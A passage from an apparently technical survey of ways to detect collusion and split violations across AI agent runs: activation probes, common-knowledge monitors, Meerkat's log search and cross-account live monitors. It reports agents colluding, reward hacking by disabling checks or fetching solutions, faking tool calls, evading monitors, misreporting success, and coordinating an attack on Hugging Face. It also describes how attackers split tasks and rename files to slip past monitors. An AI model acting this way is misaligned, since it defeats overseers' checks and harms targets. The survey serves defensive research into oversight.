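From the second row to the last, the number of runs and their length both roughly doubled, and the time increased by a factor of 39. A deployed assistant can produce 155 conversations in minutes. On a logic puzzle about what children can deduce from each other's answers, MoSo took 0.4 seconds with nine children, while a version that tried subsets exceeded its one-minute limit with four children.

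A more basic problem for an auditor of collusion is that the monitor can show that a plan was not common knowledge, but can never show that it was. New runs can only enlarge X, so they cannot undo a finding that common knowledge was absent, but a later run may always break common knowledge that seemed to hold. Agents may also collude on less than common knowledge, for example if each is willing to take a small risk.

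Beutner and colleagues ran their tests on simulated systems, puzzles and planning problems, not language models. Rose and colleagues mention common knowledge in their framework for agents but neither define nor test it. Monitoring it in language-model agents would require a rule for when two runs look the same to an agent. If the rule requires identical text, almost no two runs will match, so almost every set X will contain only one run, and every fact true of that run will appear to be common knowledge.

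### Detectors that read activations

An operator with access to the models' internals can look for collusion in a single run. Rose and colleagues train a probe to separate the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones, and combine the scores of all the agents in a group. The simplest of their five methods for combining scores takes the highest one. Another method, which compares the two highest scores with the rest, works best when exactly two agents collude.

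The probes are trained on 50 committee scenarios from the NARCBench benchmark, in which some of the four members secretly steer a vote. In one very different test, two blackjack players agree on a code in private, and one then uses table talk to signal the card count to the other. On each of four open-weight models, the best method separated colluding from honest games with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples, caught 11 of the 20 colluding games. But no method was best on every task, so an operator who must choose one in advance should expect a lower score.

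The probes transferred only partly to environments in which agents colluded without being instructed to. A detector would be most useful in such environments, because in one of them the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 episodes.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), a later study, suggests why the transfer is poor. In NARCBench, every colluder has been instructed to collude and no honest agent has, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction with a note that they had declined. They also let some agents choose freely whether to collude. Most of the agents were copies of Qwen3-14B.

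| Colluders compared with refusers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained by NARCBench's method | 0.46 |
| Probe trained with refusers among the honest agents | 1.00 |
| The same probe, with the instruction removed from the context | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

The first probe could not tell colluders from refusers at all. The second separated them perfectly, but mostly by detecting the instruction and the note. The last row is evidence that activations also reflect the agent's decision, though not strongly enough for a usable alarm. A version of the probe in that row caught 45% of attempts, with false alarms on 1% of honest episodes.

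All these tests compare runs that differ in one respect, such as the instruction or the agent's choice. Developers can therefore compare runs to learn what a single-run detector responds to, even if nobody can replay the deployed system.

Scoring a detector after the vote can also inflate its results. A rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored the detectors before the vote. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had argued for the option in public by then, so a monitor that read only the public discussion had little evidence to use. Even a classifier given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

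Probes respond to more than instructions. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The second probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, the probe also flagged 21% of the runs with honestly trained agents. An operator would have to reset the threshold for each new setting.

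Mohsin and Rahman also applied their probe to published episodes in which agents had colluded openly and without being told to. The probe's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. A simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because the agents had stated their plans in the channel.

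## Searching stored logs for runs that break a rule together

Sometimes an auditor has only stored transcripts and a rule in plain English, such as "no user may build ransomware". Nobody has written the rule as a formula, and the auditor cannot rerun the system. If an attacker has split the work over several conversations, the auditor also does not know how many transcripts together show the violation. A log of 600 transcripts has about 36 million sets of three and 640 billion sets of five, far too many to read one by one.

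Attackers already split work across sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign against thirty targets, which Anthropic reported in 2025. The attackers gave Claude Code small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### How Meerkat searches

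Stein and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, built a tool called Meerkat for this problem. The documentation of the published code, BrachioLab's *Meerkat*, describes these steps:

1. A language model scores every transcript against the rule. In the ransomware example, the script that encrypts files might get a moderate score and the payment page a low one.
2. An embedding model turns each transcript into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar transcripts. Software groups the transcripts into clusters, and a language model labels each cluster.
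3. An agent receives the rule, the scores, the clusters and all the transcripts. It can search the files for words, run short programs and read whatever looks promising.
4. The agent returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, with its confidence and evidence that cites particular files.
5. If the verdict is fail, the model scores how relevant each transcript is to the violation.

The agent uses the scores and clusters to decide where to look, not as proof, because both can mislead. For example, an encryption script and a page that demands Bitcoin may end up in different clusters, and the agent then needs another clue, such as a shared file name, to connect them.

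Patterns that recur in many transcripts call for a different design. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) has some agents read a sample of transcripts and propose hypotheses, which other agents test on the whole log. Experts who used the resulting reports improved a scaffold (the software around a model) by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the best alternative. But a sample will usually miss a violation that involves only a few transcripts. If three transcripts out of 600 together break a rule, a random sample of 60 has about a 0.1% chance of containing all three and a 73% chance of containing none.

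### How often the search succeeds

Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on five collections in which each transcript was labelled as part of a violation or not, and on three real collections. The largest had 600 transcripts. They compared Meerkat with four kinds of monitor: one that reads each transcript alone, one that keeps a buffer of earlier material, one that accumulates suspicion using Bayes' rule, and an agent that searches the files without Meerkat's structure.

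The measure was average precision, which is higher when a monitor ranks the relevant transcripts nearer the top. For each relevant transcript, we take the fraction of transcripts ranked at or above it that are relevant, then average these fractions, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If two transcripts are relevant and the monitor ranks them second and fifth, the average precision is (1/2 + 2/5)/2, or 0.45.

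In one setting, the monitor that read each transcript alone scored near zero and Meerkat scored 0.142. Meerkat's score is about what a list would get if every seventh transcript in it were relevant. Such a list would be useful to an auditor who can read a hundred transcripts, but it isn't accurate enough to justify blocking users automatically.

Meerkat's detection rate rose from 10% of attempts to 50% when the agent did 13 times as much reasoning. Repeating the shorter search 13 times would detect the violation at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹³, or 75%, if attempts were independent. Real attempts probably tend to miss the same things, since they start from the same transcripts and use the same model, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Still, an auditor with a fixed budget should try several short searches before a long one.

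### Cheating in benchmark logs

The real collections included logs from benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. Meerkat found a scaffold that cheated in the Terminal-Bench logs. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes several cases of improper help. A scaffold called Pilot uploaded each task's folder of tests when it set up the agent, which its developer called an accident. ForgeCode's agent sometimes downloaded a solution from the internet and put it in its own instruction file. Terminal-Bench removed Pilot from the leaderboard and changed the scores of the affected ForgeCode trials to 0.

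One transcript that records such an upload or download is enough to show that the run was invalid. Comparing transcripts helps establish who was responsible, because a step that occurs in every run probably comes from the scaffold and not the model. Terminal-Bench takes down a submission if the developer cheated, but if the model exploited a loophole (reward hacking), it only rescores the trial. A third scaffold, OB-1, had encrypted solutions in its program file. A transcript need not contain any trace of them, so searching the logs might never reveal them.

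Meerkat also found reward hacking in logs of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Hamin and Edelman had searched for the same behaviour in 2025 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), using an AI tool on the center's own stored logs. Their figures are lower bounds:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of logs with a successful solution due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
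| Cybench | Looked up answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

CAISI warns that spot checks may miss behaviour this rare. If 0.3% of transcripts contain cheating, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 74% chance of seeing none.

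People can also lead the search. The tool *Hodoscope* displays agents' actions as points, and a reviewer can click a point to read the surrounding run. Its developers found a previously unknown loophole in Commit0, a benchmark that strips most of the code from a real project and asks the agent to rewrite it. An auditor should also check for faults in the task itself. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

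### An audit of 1,300 transcripts

Another audit of stored transcripts followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to isolate them from one another. Many of the agents, usually those mistakenly given an impossible task, looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

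A single transcript can show that its agent joined the attack, but seeing how the agents divided the work requires comparing transcripts. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others. The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with that agent.

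The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They spent roughly $400,000 in model credits and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. A third described a deceptive code change without making clear that it was malicious. Meerkat also depends on a model's reading of long transcripts, so it will probably make similar errors.

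The log also had errors and gaps. In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the fakes that METR found were small, obvious experiments. METR estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Gaps matter more when a violation involves several runs. If each run has an independent 90% chance of being in the log, a witness of five runs is complete only 59% of the time.

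Searching stored logs can also come too late. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on July 19.

### Catching split tasks while they happen

If we know the parts of a forbidden task in advance, a simple program can watch for them. *Magnet* (2026) lists the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an e-mail template and hosting instructions. The monitor records which capabilities each session has supplied and combines the records of all of a user's sessions:

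`V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ`

Each v is a row of ones and zeros, and V has a one wherever any session does. The monitor therefore needs only one bit of storage per capability for each user, no matter how many sessions there are. But a web developer may innocently collect all three capabilities, and an attacker can spread them over three accounts.

Brown and colleagues address the second problem with a live monitor that compares requests from different accounts. They first built a test attack in which one model gave small tasks, worded as ordinary engineering, to agents that did not know the overall goal. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught nearly all comparable attacks carried out in a single conversation but only 20% of the distributed ones.

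Their monitor scores each request for suspicion and assigns it to the most similar cluster of earlier requests. When several moderate scores accumulate in a cluster, a language model reads that cluster's most suspicious transcripts together. The monitor compares each new request with the clusters' centres instead of every earlier transcript, so it adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The table shows the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request and, in brackets, the share of harmless conversations it disrupted.

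| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor across accounts | Standard monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% (2.35–3.09%) | 75.0% (2.72%) |
| 100 | 65.8% (1.47%) | 55% (1.47%) |

The improvement is modest, and a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means disrupting about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations, which is more than the total of 272 harmful ones. Six testers with full access to the monitor found that they could spread an attack over several clusters by renaming files or changing the vocabulary. Brown and colleagues responded by having the monitor examine several related clusters at once, though they concede that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

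### A search without a guarantee

An exact HyperLTL monitor needs a formula with a fixed number of trace variables, but no fixed number of runs covers every violation of the ransomware rule. Meerkat's main advantage is that its agent can return different numbers of transcripts, such as two or twenty.

When Meerkat returns a fail, a person can read the cited transcripts and check whether they break the rule together. The person may still have to establish that the transcripts are connected. If two strangers each asked for half of a ransomware program, neither has the whole program. Similar wording in two transcripts does not prove that one attacker controls both accounts.

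A pass from Meerkat is much weaker evidence. If an exact monitor raises no alarm, no combination of runs in the log breaks the rule, provided that the labels are right. Meerkat's agent chooses what to read, so a pass means only that it found nothing. In the harder test above, it detected the violation in 10% of its shorter attempts. Stein and colleagues give no bound on how often it misses one.

Some of Meerkat's results also do not measure the ability to connect runs. BrachioLab's example of a rule, that an agent must not exploit hidden tests or other shortcuts, is a trace property. Several of the evaluation tasks also contain violations that are visible in a single run. Clustering can still help an auditor find such runs among hundreds of others, but a monitor that reads every transcript separately could in principle catch them all. Violations in practice are often visible in a single run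 too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an audit of 8,600 real coding sessions, found that agents evaded monitors in about 2% of sessions and misrepresented their success in about 2%. One session could show either kind of violation.

A fairer test of witness search would remove the signs a single run leaves. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) attempts this with 12 scenarios in which software softened the wording of each message but kept the parts the attack needs. Softer wording makes the signs harder to see but does not prove they are gone, whereas Xu's coin flip did prove this for leaks between customers.

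### Why the matching run is usually missing

An attacker who splits a task has to make every request, so a complete log of a finished attack contains every run needed to show the violation. But for the formulas about a user's identity or an agent's private state, nobody has a reason to produce the second run. For example, Ana asks about her essay once, and no stranger submits the same essay with the same question.

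Suppose two runs are comparable only if they agree on n yes-or-no facts about the request and the permitted view, and each fact is independent and equally likely to be true or false. Any two runs then match with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and 600 transcripts form 179,700 pairs.

| Facts that must agree | Expected matching pairs in 600 transcripts |
|---|---|
| 10 | 175 |
| 20 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.0002 |

Real requests are less evenly spread, so common questions will match more often. But a matching pair is useful only if the two runs differ in the protected input, and the log has to record that input. An auditor who sees an agent's messages but not its private file cannot tell which pairs to compare, however good the search is.

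Looser matching produces more pairs but weaker evidence. An engineer and a schoolchild who both ask about a bridge are probably asking for different things, and a search agent could find a plausible reason for almost any difference between the answers. Even with an exact match, the answers could differ by chance if the model samples its answers randomly.

Operators can still use near matches to choose what to test. If Meerkat finds that an assistant praised one user's essay and criticised a similar one from another user, an operator with access to the assistant can resubmit the first essay under the second user's name.
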